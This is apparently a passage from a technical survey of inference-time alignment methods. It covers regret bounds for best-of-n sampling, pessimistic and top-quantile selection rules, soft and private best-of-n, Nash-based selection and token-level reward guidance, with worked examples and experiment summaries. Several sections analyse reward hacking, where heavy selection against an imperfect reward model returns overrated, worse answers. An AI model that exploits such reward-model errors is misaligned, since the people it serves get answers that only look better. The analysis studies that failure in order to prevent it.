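This gap reflects a real loss, not just a weakness of the proof. Suppose that 1% of π_ref's answers are worth 0.5 less than the rest, but the reward model scores them slightly higher. The mean squared error is about 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025, so ε is 0.05 as before. A single draw loses only 0.005 on average. With n = 100, the batch contains at least one of the overrated answers 63% of the time, and best-of-n then returns one, for an average loss of 0.32. The same construction works for other values of n if the overrated answers have probability 1/n and an error of ε√n. The mean squared error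 stays the same, and the loss grows in proportion to √n.

A small n avoids that failure but does badly on other problems. Huang and colleagues show that any algorithm that draws n answers, with n below about 1/ε, has regret of order 1/n on some problem because it has too few answers to choose from. The two lower bounds, 1/n and ε√n, both equal ε^(2/3) at n = ε^(−2/3). So for every n, best-of-n has regret of at least ε^(2/3) on some problem, up to logarithmic factors, even when C is small. Huang and colleagues reach the floor with a different selection rule.

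### A stronger coverage condition

Best-of-n does better if π* never makes any answer much more likely than π_ref does. Let C_∞ be the largest value of π*(y)/π_ref(y) over all answers, where C was an average. For n of at least C_∞, the regret is at most a constant times

R × exp(−n/C_∞) + √(nε²)

The search term now shrinks exponentially in n, so a smaller n is enough. Setting n to about C_∞ log(R/ε) gives a bound of order √(C_∞ε² log(R/ε)), which is linear in ε up to a logarithmic factor. When π* is π_ref restricted to its correct answers, π*/π_ref is the same for every correct answer, so C_∞ equals C. In the example, with n = 30, the search term is 0.05 and the other term is 0.27, so the bound is 0.32 instead of 0.84.

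For open-ended text, C_∞ can be far larger than C. Suppose π* gives a certain answer a probability of 10⁻⁴ and π_ref gives it 10⁻⁸. That answer alone makes C_∞ at least 10,000, but it adds only 1 to C. Huang and colleagues therefore expect best-of-n to be close to optimal on tasks with right-or-wrong answers, and to fall short when the evaluation is finer, for example when it covers the steps of a proof as well as the result.

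### The guarantee for win rate

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block object to using the average true score as the goal. Developers usually train reward models on comparisons and evaluate chat models by win rate, so there may be no meaningful true score to average. Mean squared error also depends on the scale of the scores, while best-of-n uses only their order.

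They measure regret as a shortfall in win rate against π_ref, with wins determined by r*. They measure the reward model's error by the pairwise error ε_pw, which is the average penalty over pairs of answers drawn from π_ref. The penalty for a pair is 1 if r and r* give different winners, ½ if exactly one of them gives a tie, and 0 otherwise.

For coverage they use the E_M divergence:

E_M = average of max(π*(y)/π_ref(y) − M, 0) over answers y drawn from π_ref

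E_M is the amount of π*'s probability that exceeds M times π_ref's. If π* samples only from the best 10% of π_ref's answers, each of them is ten times as likely as under π_ref, so E₅ is 0.1 × (10 − 5) = 0.5 and E₁₀ is zero. A rare answer has little effect on E_M, and the one that pushed C_∞ to 10,000 adds less than 0.0001 whatever M is.

Sriraman and Block prove that the win-rate regret of best-of-n is at most a constant times

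n × ε_pw × log(1/ε_pw) + E_M, with M = n / log(1/ε_pw)

As before, one term grows with n and the other shrinks. The proof introduces a policy π*_M, the closest one to π* that makes no answer more than M times as likely as π_ref does. It then gets from π* to best-of-n in three steps:

1. Replace π* with π*_M, and the true judge with the reward model. Changing the policy costs at most E_M in win rate. Changing the judge costs at most M × ε_pw, since π*_M can magnify the pairwise errors at most M times.
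2. Compare π*_M with best-of-n, with the reward model as judge. Given n draws from π_ref, one could imitate π*_M by rejection sampling: accept each draw with probability π*_M(y)/(M × π_ref(y)), and return the first one accepted. This imitation costs at most ½exp(−n/M), because it occasionally accepts nothing. Best-of-n takes the highest-scoring answer from the same n draws, so by the reward model's scores it does at least as well.
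3. Bring back the true judge. Best-of-n can magnify the pairwise errors at most n times, so this costs at most n × ε_pw.

The total is E_M + (M + n) × ε_pw + ½exp(−n/M), for any M. This explicit bound is slightly tighter than the theorem's, which has an extra logarithm in its first term.

They also let us compute an example without guessing constants. Let π* sample from the best 10% of answers, which gives it a win rate of 95%, and set M = 10. A single draw wins half the time, so its regret is 0.45. If ε_pw is 0.01, the best choice is n = 16, which guarantees a regret of at most 0.36. If ε_pw is 0.001, n = 39 guarantees a regret of at most 0.06.

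### Limits for every algorithm

Sriraman and Block show that no other method could do much better in the worst case. For any algorithm in the sample-and-evaluate framework, there is a problem on which its win-rate regret is at least a constant times the smallest value, over all M, of

M × ε_pw + E_M

This matches the upper bound up to a logarithmic factor, provided that best-of-n uses the right n.

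In the hard problem, the reward model gives every answer the same score. The true reward is 1 on a small hidden set of answers and 0 on all others. Most pairs of answers are tied under both rewards, so ε_pw is still small. Suppose the hidden set has probability 1% under π_ref and 10% under π*. The scores give no information about where the set is, and for any algorithm, there is a set of this size from which it returns an answer at most 2% of the time. The regret is half the difference in probability, or at least four percentage points.

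Even with a perfect reward model, an algorithm that must return one of its own samples needs about M log(1/δ) draws to reduce its regret to δ against a policy that samples from the best 1/M of answers. For the best 1% and a regret of 0.05, it needs at least 230 draws. Best-of-n needs the same order of magnitude, so it is also close to optimal in computation.

The main theorem measures wins against π_ref, but many evaluations use a stronger model as the opponent. Sriraman and Block extend the result to opponents that make no answer more than L times as likely as π_ref does, with an error term L times larger. For long answers, L could be enormous. They call a similar limit on the comparator, C_∞, unrealistic for long texts with non-binary rewards.

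### Why the two results are compatible

Huang et al. and Sriraman and Block can both be right, because they measure regret in different units and make different assumptions about the reward model. They agree that n needs tuning and that setting it too high causes reward hacking.

A guarantee for win rate does not imply one for expected reward. Sriraman and Block prove this with an example in which ε_pw and E_M are both close to zero while the regret in expected reward is arbitrarily large. In the example, the reward model gives the same top score to a group of answers, most of them very valuable but a few worthless, and the algorithm cannot avoid the worthless ones. Multiplying the true value of the good answers by 1,000 multiplies the regret in expected reward by 1,000 but changes no comparison between answers, so the win rate stays the same.

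Either ε_pw or the squared error can be small while the other is large. If r is twice r*, ε_pw is zero but the squared error can be large. When many answers are almost equally good, slight noise in the scores can change their order, which raises ε_pw but adds little squared error. Sriraman and Block construct an example in which the squared error is arbitrarily small but ε_pw is at least 0.20. Most of those ranking mistakes hardly matter to a user because the misranked answers differ so little in quality.

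When the true reward and the reward model both take only two values, right and wrong, expected reward and win rate differ only by a constant factor. In this case, both analyses show that a well-tuned best-of-n is close to optimal.

Sriraman and Block suggest that the suboptimality is an artifact of the earlier assumptions. This is persuasive for chat, where the data consist of preferences and the underlying reward values are partly a modelling convenience. It is less persuasive when the size of a mistake matters. If one coding answer in a hundred deletes a user's files, it counts as one lost comparison in the win rate, the same as an answer with a clumsy variable name. The two can differ in expected reward, but only if someone has assigned a sensible value to the damage.

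### Comparing the bounds with measured reward models

The win-rate guarantee is useful only when the reward model is very accurate. The bound on win-rate regret includes the term n × ε_pw, where ε_pw is the reward model's pairwise error. With a pairwise error of 0.2, this term reaches 1 at n = 5, and since regret cannot exceed 1, the bound is vacuous for n ≥ 5. It has no practical use even at n = 3, where the term is 0.6, because a single draw never has a regret above 0.5. Keeping the term below 0.1 at n = 16 requires a pairwise error of about 0.6% or less.

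Published accuracies are far from that. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists a group of nine reward models that scored between 76% and 86% on the original RewardBench, where a model picks the better of two answers, so their errors were 0.14 to 0.24. The same models scored between 50% and 69% on RewardBench 2, but there a model mostly has to pick the one good answer among four, so these scores cannot be converted into pairwise errors.

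Even the two-answer scores are only a rough guide, because ε_pw is defined on pairs of answers from π_ref to the same prompt, while benchmark pairs may come from different models and differ more clearly in quality. A correlation across many prompts can also mislead. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) found a correlation of 0.47 between a language model judge's scores and the reference labels across 5,000 prompts. Much of this came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing among answers to one prompt. Within prompts the correlation was 0.27, and best-of-4 achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have achieved. The judge also gave tied scores in 67% of pairs.

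Benchmark rankings are not much better at predicting which reward model will work best. In the group of nine, the model with the highest RewardBench 2 accuracy, 68.5%, scored 52.4 with best-of-n, while one with 60.0% accuracy scored 53.6. For answers tailored to individual users, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.09 to 0.26 between three benchmarks and best-of-n results.

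Gui, Shao and colleagues measured something closer to the quantity in the theorem: how accurately reward models rank answers to the same problem. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems. Two recent reward models had rank accuracies of 74% and 81%. If we treat these as pairwise errors of 0.26 and 0.19, the theorem guarantees nothing once n reaches 4 for the first model and 6 for the second. In practice, the more accurate reward model gave its best results at n = 256, the largest value tested. The other peaked at n = 64, and its later decline was too small to distinguish from noise.

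The bound is pessimistic because it covers the case where all of the reward model's mistakes favour the answers that best-of-n returns. Real mistakes are often spread over the whole range of scores, so most of them do little harm.

The way ε_pw treats ties weakens the bound further on tasks with right-or-wrong answers. Suppose half the answers are correct and a reward model scores every correct answer above every wrong one, with no two scores exactly equal. Best-of-n then returns a correct answer whenever it has drawn one. But half of all pairs are ties under the true reward, and each incurs a penalty of ½, so ε_pw is 0.25 and the bound is vacuous from n = 4.

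A developer cannot use either theorem to choose n, because C, ε² and E_M depend on the unknown true reward or on a comparator policy that nobody has, and they vary from prompt to prompt. A developer can instead collect answers whose quality is known and find where increasing n stops helping. In the tests by Gui, Shao and colleagues, ordinary rank accuracy was almost as good as a measure restricted to the highest-scoring answers at predicting where a limit on n would help. Such tests are informative only for n up to the number of answers collected per prompt, so a test with 32 answers per prompt cannot rule out a decline at n = 1,000.

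## Selection rules designed not to worsen with more samples

In best-of-n, n sets both how many answers the method samples and how strongly it selects among them, so raising n also increases the risk of choosing an answer that the reward model overrates. Several newer rules set the strength of selection with a second parameter, and n only determines how closely the method approximates the policy which that parameter defines. Once n is large enough, further samples should change little.

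### Pessimism by rejection sampling

Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism. It keeps the usual compromise between reward and drift but replaces the KL penalty with one based on coverage. For a given prompt, the target is the policy π that maximises

expected score under π − β × ½(C_π − 1)

where C_π is the coverage coefficient of π. This penalty is a form of the chi-squared divergence. Since the reward model's average error on the answers of π is at most √(C_π ε²), penalizing C_π limits how wrong the scores can be about the answers that the policy returns. Pessimism here means giving up some apparent reward where the scores could be badly wrong.

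The exact solution is

π(y) = π_ref(y) × relu((r(y) − λ)/β)

where relu(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The number λ is a cutoff, set so that the probabilities sum to one. The policy never returns an answer that scores below λ, and above λ the weight rises in a straight line with the score. The algorithm approximates this policy in five steps:

1. Draw n answers from π_ref and score them.
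2. Find the λ for which the weights relu((r − λ)/β) average 1 over the batch.
3. Compute M = (R − λ)/β, the largest weight any answer could have if R is the maximum reward.
4. Draw up to n new answers, accept each with probability equal to its weight divided by M, and return the first one accepted.
5. If none is accepted, return one more random draw.

Suppose that five answers score 0.80, 0.65, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.20, with R = 1 and β = 0.1. For the weights to average 1, the scores above the cutoff λ must exceed it by a total of 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Keeping all five answers would require λ = (2.60 − 0.5)/5 = 0.42, but the lowest score is below that, so the algorithm drops it. With four answers, λ = (2.40 − 0.5)/4 = 0.475, which is above 0.40, so the algorithm drops the fourth answer too. With three, λ = (2.00 − 0.5)/3 = 0.5, and all three scores are above it. The weights are therefore 3, 1.5, 0.5,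 0 and 0. Dividing them by M = 5 gives acceptance probabilities of 60%, 30%, 10%, 0% and 0%.

If each new draw is equally likely to be any of these five answers, the algorithm accepts a fifth of its draws. With only five draws, it accepts nothing 33% of the time and falls back on a random answer. With 21 draws, this happens less than 1% of the time, and the algorithm returns the top answer about 60% of the time, a rate that further draws hardly change. Best-of-21 would return the top answer 99% of the time.

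A smaller β makes the selection greedier. At β = 0.02, the cutoff rises to 0.70 and only the top answer keeps any weight. At β = 0.5, the cutoff falls to 0.02, all five answers keep some weight, and the top answer's share drops to 31%.

### Regret and sample cost of pessimism

Huang and colleagues prove that the algorithm's regret in expected reward, against a comparator with coverage coefficient C, is at most a constant times

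√(Cε²) + βC + ε²/β

provided that n is at least a constant times (R/β) log(R/(βε)). The βC term is the price of holding back when the scores are right, and ε²/β is the price of trusting them when they are wrong. Setting β = ε/√C makes all three terms equal. The bound then matches the floor for any algorithm, √(Cε²), up to a constant factor, which best-of-n cannot do in general. It takes roughly R√C/ε draws, ignoring logarithms. As ε shrinks, this grows like 1/ε, somewhat faster than the ε^(−2/3) draws at which best-of-n does best.

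In the earlier example with C = 10, ε = 0.05 and R = 1, the best β is 0.016. With all unspecified constants set to 1, the three terms add up to 0.47, compared with 0.84 for best-of-n at its best n. This requires about 450 draws instead of 71. The advantage also depends on choosing β well, since the sum rises to 0.83 if β is four times too large or too small.

Huang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed β, the algorithm's performance bound holds for every sufficiently large n, so drawing more answers cannot push performance below that level. As they note, accuracy can still decline with n if it starts out better than the bound, so their term "scaling-monotonic" sounds stronger than what they prove.

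A KL penalty would instead give each answer a weight proportional to exp(r/β), and sampling from that policy can require far more draws. The number of draws rejection sampling needs grows with the largest ratio between an answer's new and old probabilities. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, this ratio is at most 11 under the chi-squared penalty but can reach exp(10), or about 22,000, under the KL penalty. In general, the number of draws under the KL penalty can grow like exp(R/β).

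The KL penalty can also be too weak to contain a large error. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is worthless but scores 1, while the others are worth 0.5 and score 0.5. The KL policy returns the worthless answer 1.5% of the time at β = 0.1 and 69% of the time at β = 0.05. The chi-squared policy returns it 0.06% and 0.11% of the time at the same two values. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that on some problems no β gives the KL policy the guarantee that pessimism has.

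### How pessimism performs in experiments

Huang and colleagues compared pessimism with best-of-n on GSM8K, the mathematics and chemistry questions of MMLU (a multiple-choice test), and MATH, a set of competition problems. They generated about 20,000 answers per prompt and repeatedly drew smaller samples from them. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single draw from Phi-3-Mini, with best-of-n at n = 2¹³ = 8,192 first and pessimism second. The reward models run from the smallest (1.4 billion parameters) to the largest (7 billion).

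| Task | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ARMO-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −5.6 / +0.9 | +4.1 / +5.6 | +12.1 / +12.0 | +13.1 / +12.4 |
| MMLU | −5.6 / −0.7 | +7.6 / +14.3 | +25.4 / +24.5 | +16.2 / +21.1 |
| MATH | +3.3 / +3.4 | +15.4 / +18.4 | +41.7 / +41.5 | +21.7 / +26.7 |

Pessimism did better in eight of the twelve cases, but most of the differences are small compared with the margins of error, which are about 1 point on GSM8K and 4 to 6 on the other tasks. The clear exception is GSM8K with OASST, where best-of-n made the answers worse and pessimism did not.

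Huang and colleagues suspect that many differences were insignificant because every answer in these tasks is either right or wrong, and they expect best-of-n to be close to optimal in that case. They did not test tasks with finer grading.

The comparison also gives pessimism an advantage, because it uses the best β for each case but fixes n at 8,192 for best-of-n. Sriraman and Block read the same paper's results as showing that best-of-n with a tuned n mostly does better, either in accuracy or in the number of samples needed. The results therefore support pessimism mainly as protection for someone who cannot tell when to stop sampling. The experiments also departed from the algorithm by returning the best-of-n answer instead of a random one when rejection sampling accepted nothing, which matters at small n.

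Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, ran a similar comparison with the same four reward models and the instruction-tuned Phi-3-Mini, at n = 4,096. Pessimism did better in nine of twelve cases and was never behind by more than 0.2 points. However, some results differed greatly between the two papers. On MMLU with Llama-RM, for example, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 12.7%, whereas Huang and colleagues had found a gain of 25.4%. Neither paper isolates the cause, so the size of any single gain deserves little weight.

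### Picking at random from the top answers

Sriraman and Block propose a simpler rule, which draws n answers, ranks them by score, and returns one at random from the top n/M, rounded up. With M = 10, the rule picks among the best 10 of 100 answers, or the best 100 of 1,000. As n grows, the returned answer approaches a random draw from the top 1/M of answers that π_ref could give. If n is no larger than M, the rule is the same as best-of-n.

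This policy maximises the expected score minus R times its E_M divergence from π_ref. Raising an answer's probability above M times its value under π_ref incurs a penalty of R per unit of excess, and no improvement in score can exceed R. The best policy therefore raises the highest-scoring answers exactly to that limit until the total probability reaches one.

The rule's regret in win rate is at most a constant times

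E_M + M × ε_pw + 1/n

where ε_pw is the reward model's pairwise error and E_M is measured for the comparator. Only the last term depends on n, and it shrinks. The proof follows the three steps used for best-of-n, but the rule makes no answer more than M times as likely, so M replaces n wherever the reward model's errors enter. By the reward model's own scores, a random draw from the top 1/M wins 1 − 1/(2M) of the time against π_ref, and the finite sample loses at most another 1/n.

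Together, these steps bound the regret by E_M + 2M × ε_pw + 1/n. If the comparator samples from the best 10% of answers, M = 10 makes E_M zero. With ε_pw = 0.01 and n = 100, the regret is then at most 0.21, while the proof for best-of-n gives a bound of 0.36 at its best n. With ε_pw = 0.001, the bounds are 0.03 and 0.06 respectively. The guarantee is weaker when the opponent is a model other than π_ref, because that model's answers may cluster around the cutoff, where small sampling errors decide which answer wins. The last term then becomes √(M/n), which at M = 10 is still 0.1 after 1,000 draws.

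Sriraman and Block also prove that, for any factor, there is a problem on which pessimism's win-rate regret exceeds that of the top-quantile rule by at least that factor, even with the best β. Pessimism depends on the size of the gaps between scores, while win rate depends only on which answer is better. Squeezing the top scores closer together leaves every comparison unchanged but makes pessimism treat those answers as nearly equal unless β shrinks too.

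Using the size of the gaps between scores can also help when their order is misleading. In an earlier example, 1% of answers were worth 0.5 less than the rest but scored slightly higher, and best-of-100 lost 0.32 on average. With M = 10 and many draws, the top-quantile rule returns one of these answers 10% of the time and loses 0.05 on average. If their scores are only 0.01 higher, pessimism with β = 0.1 returns one about 1.1% of the time and loses about 0.005.

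The top-quantile rule is much easier to implement, since it needs neither normalization nor rejection sampling. It still requires choosing M, whose best value depends on the unknown ε_pw and on the comparator. Sriraman and Block expect plain best-of-n to remain dominant wherever protection against a large n is unnecessary, and they concede that their rule may be too conservative in practice.

### Soft best-of-n and private selection

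Soft best-of-n draws n answers and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(r/β), so higher scores are favoured but not certain to win. The temperature β moves the method between best-of-n, as β approaches zero, and a random draw, as β becomes large. As n grows, the result approaches π_β, the exact solution to the KL-regularized objective. Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, prove that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the KL divergence of π_β from the soft best-of-n policy is at most

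sinh(1/(2β))² / n

They also show that the 1/n rate cannot be improved in general. The constant matters more than the rate, because under KL regularization it again grows exponentially in 1/β. At β = 0.5 the constant is 1.4, so about 140 draws bring the bound down to 0.01. At β = 0.1 it is about 5,500, and the same bound requires about 550,000 draws.

Soft best-of-n can improve on best-of-n even when it doesn't get close to π_β. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) find in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that it performs better under some conditions when the reward model is prone to over-optimization. Khalaf and colleagues use it to hedge against reward hacking but point out that n and β can be hard to set together. Their HedgeTune procedure searches for the setting with the highest true reward, which requires a set of answers with known true rewards.

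Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of answers, one plus a Poisson variable with mean μ, and returns the highest-scoring one. If scores are spread uniformly, adjusting μ alone comes very close to the optimal trade-off between score and KL divergence. However, μ controls both how many answers are drawn and how strongly the method selects for score, so a large μ can still cause reward hacking.

Jain and colleagues derive soft best-of-n from differential privacy. The answers that a reward model selects can leak information about the human judgements in its training data. Differential privacy limits this leak by requiring that adding or removing one person's data change the probability of any returned answer by a factor of at most exp(b), where b is the privacy budget. Adding random noise to each score before taking the maximum can meet this requirement. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution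 with scale β, the result is exactly soft best-of-n with temperature β. Privacy requires β to be at least 2Δ/b, where Δ is the most that one person's data can change any score.

Jain and colleagues find that the best temperature for answer quality is about ε/√C. If privacy requires no more noise than this temperature already adds, it does not reduce answer quality further. With Δ = 0.1, C = 2 and ε = 0.35, any privacy budget above about 0.8 meets this condition. The result assumes that the reward model's errors follow a bell curve, which excludes the rare, very large errors that cause KL regularization to fail. It also requires exponentially many draws, and a developer cannot check the threshold without knowing C.

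They therefore built a private version of pessimism, which adds noise to the cutoff and to each score. On GSM8K, it kept 84% to 98% of ordinary pessimism's accuracy gain across the four reward models. The developer must choose both β and the noise level, and leakage still accumulates over many prompts.

### Adapting to the distribution of scores

A single setting may not suit every prompt. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) chooses between a soft best-of-n rule and a more cautious one for each prompt, based on how the scores are distributed near their maximum. With scores scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it models the chance that an answer scores within u of the maximum as u^(1/κ). Under this model, 79% of answers score above 0.9 when κ = 10, but only one in ten billion does when κ = 0.1. The paper calls a large κ a heavy tail, although the term usually refers to rare extreme values,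 not to many answers near a ceiling.

The method estimates κ from the K + 1 highest scores in the batch with the Hill estimator, which averages the logarithms of the gaps to the maximum relative to the gap of the (K + 1)th score. It then sets

α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀)

and picks an answer with probability proportional to (1 + (α − 1)r/β)^(1/(α−1)). As α approaches 1, this becomes soft best-of-n. At α = 2 the weight is linear in the score. The argument for adapting comes from an upper bound on regret. When high scores are rare, aggressive selection is needed to pick them out. When they are common, it gains little and increases the exposure to reward-model errors.

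The table shows how the different rules would treat the five answers from the worked example.

| Rule | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.20 | Left to tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-5 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | n |
| Pessimism, β = 0.1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0 | 0 | β |
| Top-quantile, M = 2 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0 | 0 | M |
| Soft best-of-n, β = 0.1 | 75% | 17% | 6% | 1% | <1% | β, n |
| Best-of-Tails, β = 0.1, κ₀ = 0.1, K = 2 | 30% | 25% | 21% | 15% | 9% | β, κ₀, K |

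Best-of-Tails is the mildest rule here because its linear weight, 1 + r/β, omits the cutoff λ that Huang and colleagues subtract, so low-scoring answers keep much of their weight. At α = 2, no value of β could raise the top answer's share above 31%.

Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails on GSM8K, MMLU and MATH with three base models and four reward models, for n up to 1,024. As n grew, best-of-n and soft best-of-n eventually lost true reward, while pessimism levelled off early. Best-of-Tails reached a higher peak than pessimism and avoided the decline. They saw the same pattern on AlpacaFarm, a set of open-ended instructions, using another reward model as a proxy for human judgement. But the formula they give for their pessimism baseline also lacks the cutoff and makes the weights proportional to the score. If the experiments used that formula, the early plateau may not apply to the original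 algorithm.

Best-of-Tails would treat two reward models alike if they produced the same distribution of scores, even if only one of them was accurate among the highest scores. Hsu and colleagues warn that the estimate of κ is noisy below about 50 samples and that their formula for α is a heuristic. In most of their tests, they set κ₀ to the median estimate across prompts and K to √n.

### Choosing without a single score

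All of these rules assume that a single score for each answer is enough to rank them. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time, no set of scores can represent their preferences. A method that always returns the same answer will then lose 70% of comparisons with one of the others. Returning each answer a third of the time avoids this, because no single answer beats that mixture more than half the time.

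*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) turns this idea into a selection rule called Best-of-Nash. The rule draws n answers and uses a preference model to estimate, for every pair, the chance that people prefer one answer to the other. It then solves a linear program for a Nash equilibrium, which is a mixture of the n answers that none of them beats more than half the time by the model's estimates. It returns an answer drawn at random from this mixture.

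Their measure of regret is the duality gap, which is twice the amount by which the strongest opposing answer's true win rate exceeds one half. A gap of 0.3 means that some answer beats the mixture 65% of the time. They prove that the gap is at most

3 × ε × C_uni

when n is at least 4 log(2/ε) × C_uni. Here ε is the root-mean-square error of the preference model's probabilities, and C_uni is the largest coverage coefficient that any policy could have. The bound does not grow with n, and no algorithm can improve on it by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

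C_uni equals one divided by the probability of the rarest possible answer. With ten equally likely answers and ε = 0.01, the theorem guarantees a gap of at most 0.3 from 212 draws. For long texts, the rarest answer is so improbable that the bound becomes vacuous and the required n is impractically large. By contrast, the guarantee for pessimism depends only on the square root of π_ref's coverage of one chosen comparator.

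The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. With 64 answers per prompt from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Best-of-Nash raised the win rate against reference answers from 62.9% to 73.5% on summarization, from 44.1% to 68.8% on HelpSteer2 (general helpfulness), and from 23.9% to 48.8% on UltraFeedback (instruction following). Another language model judged the comparisons on 100 prompts per dataset. The baseline is a single draw, so these figures do not separate the gain from handling circular preferences from the gain from having 64 answers to choose from.

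Best-of-Nash has only n to tune and no regularization parameter, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of n. For 64 answers, it needs 2,016 comparisons, while best-of-n needs 64 scores. A faster variant, Nash Mirror Descent, replaces the linear program with repeated small adjustments to the mixture, which adds a step-size parameter β and a number of rounds. It needs the same comparisons and had slightly lower win rates on all three datasets. The theory uses β = 2, but performance on the summarization task hardly changed with β.

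## Guiding each token with a reward or value estimate

All the selection rules so far choose among finished answers. Token-level guidance adjusts token probabilities during generation, which can require far fewer draws. If the target policy at most doubles the probability of any token, the probability of a whole 200-token answer can rise by a factor of 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, and rejection sampling of whole answers could need that many draws. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) point out in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* that a sampler given the right weight for each token needs only one pass, with about two proposals per token, though finding those weights is difficult.

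### The exact token rule

The target is again π_β(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), the policy that maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence. To write from π_β one token at a time, we need its probability for each next token. Let s be the answer so far. Adding up π_β over all answers that begin with s gives

π_β(s) = π_ref(s) × (average of exp(r/β) over π_ref's continuations of s) / Z

The value function V* puts that average back on the scale of the reward (it has nothing to do with the vocabulary size V):

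V*(s) = β × log(average of exp(r/β) over π_ref's continuations of s)

The probability of token v after s is π_β(s, v) divided by π_β(s). The constant Z cancels, leaving

π_β(v | s) = π_ref(v | s) × exp((V*(s, v) − V*(s))/β)

V*(s) is the same for every candidate token, so the rule is to multiply each token's probability by exp(V*(s, v)/β) and rescale. Sampling this way reproduces π_β exactly.

Many methods replace V* with the expected reward, which is only an approximation. Suppose π_ref gives tokens A and B equal probability. After A the final reward is 0 or 2 with equal chance, and after B it is always 1. With β = 1, the choice of value changes the odds as follows:

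| Value used | Value of A | Value of B | Chance of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward under π_ref | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Exact V* | 1.43 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Best reachable reward | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

A should get more than half the probability because guidance continues after it. After A, π_β picks the continuation with reward 2 about 88% of the time. The expected reward leaves out this later guidance, and the best reachable reward is calculated as if the guidance always succeeded.

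When β is large compared with the spread of rewards, V* is roughly the expected reward plus the variance divided by 2β, so the expected reward approximates it well. At β = 10, the exact rule and the expected-reward rule both give A a probability of 0.50. At β = 0.1, the exact rule gives A a probability above 0.999, while the expected-reward rule still gives 0.50.

A small β also makes V* hard to estimate from samples. If one continuation in 1,000 earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, then at β = 0.1 that continuation contributes 96% of the average of exp(r/β). A sample of 100 continuations would miss it 90% of the time. Practical methods therefore use a substitute for V*, and three of them illustrate the main options.

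### ARGS: scoring unfinished text

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, took the most direct route and applied an ordinary reward model to the unfinished answer. At each position, the method takes the k most probable tokens and computes

score(v) = LM(v | s) + w × r(s, v)

where LM is the language model's own score for the token and w sets the strength of guidance. The greedy version picks the token with the highest score, and a stochastic version samples among the k candidates. If LM is the log-probability and the sampling temperature is 1, this is the exact rule restricted to k tokens, with r(s, v) in place of V*(s, v) and w = 1/β.

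That substitution has no theoretical support, and Khanov and colleagues prove no guarantee for it. They trained the reward model on complete answers, so its score for half a sentence may not predict how the answer will end. The model can give a good opening a low score because it treats the opening as a complete, very short answer.

The method needs no training beyond the reward model, but it calls that model k times per token. With k = 10, a 200-token answer takes 2,000 calls. Reusing stored computation for the shared text reduces the computation per call. With a 2.7-billion-parameter OPT model and a small reward model, answers took 1.9 times as long as under greedy decoding.

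Khanov and colleagues tested the greedy version with a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness. With k = 10 and w = 1.5, the average reward was 19.56% higher than with plain greedy decoding, as scored by the same reward model that guided the search. GPT-4 rated the guided answer at least as highly as the plain greedy one on 64.33% of 300 prompts. When the comparison was with two standard random sampling methods, this share was 54% to 55%.

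These win-or-tie rates count every tie as a success, so they tend to be higher than the win rates in earlier sections. If a judge declares 20% of pairs tied, two equally good methods each score 60%, so a rate of 54% may mean no improvement.

As w increased, the reward also rose up to a point, then fell, and the text became less coherent. Khanov and colleagues suspect that strong guidance favours short-term reward. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) still uses ARGS as a token-level baseline, with 25 candidates per token and weights of 0.5 or 1.

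### Controlled decoding: learning to predict the final reward

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, dealt with the mismatch by training a separate model, the prefix scorer, on unfinished text. It predicts the expected final reward if π_ref writes the rest. They describe two ways to train it:

- CD-FUDGE samples answers from π_ref and trains the scorer to predict each answer's final reward from every prefix of that answer.
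- CD-Q uses the fact that a prefix's expected reward equals the average over its possible next tokens. It trains each prediction towards the average of the predictions one token later, and towards the actual reward at the end. The training answers need not come from π_ref.

At each step, the method multiplies each candidate token's probability by exp(predicted value/β). The scorer evaluates all candidate tokens in one call, so a 200-token answer takes 200 calls.

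Mudgal and colleagues prove that this rule is the unique optimum of a tokenwise objective. It chooses the next token's distribution to maximise expected final reward minus β times the KL divergence at that token, assuming π_ref writes all later tokens. Under that objective, the example's answer of 0.50 is correct. They note that this objective is more restrictive than the whole-answer one. They also show that, under regularity conditions, CD-FUDGE training converges to a stationary point of the ideal loss. Neither result bounds the error of the trained scorer.

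In experiments with a small PaLM 2 model, how well tokenwise control worked depended on how predictable the reward was. When the reward was the length of the reply, tokenwise control gave a better trade-off between reward and drift than several training methods. For helpfulness and harmlessness, it barely improved on the baselines and did worse than best-of-n, even though the comparison used an upper-bound formula for best-of-n's drift. On test pairs of complete answers, the prefix scorers picked the human-preferred answer only about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model. Using the same scorers to choose among blocks of several tokens worked considerably better.

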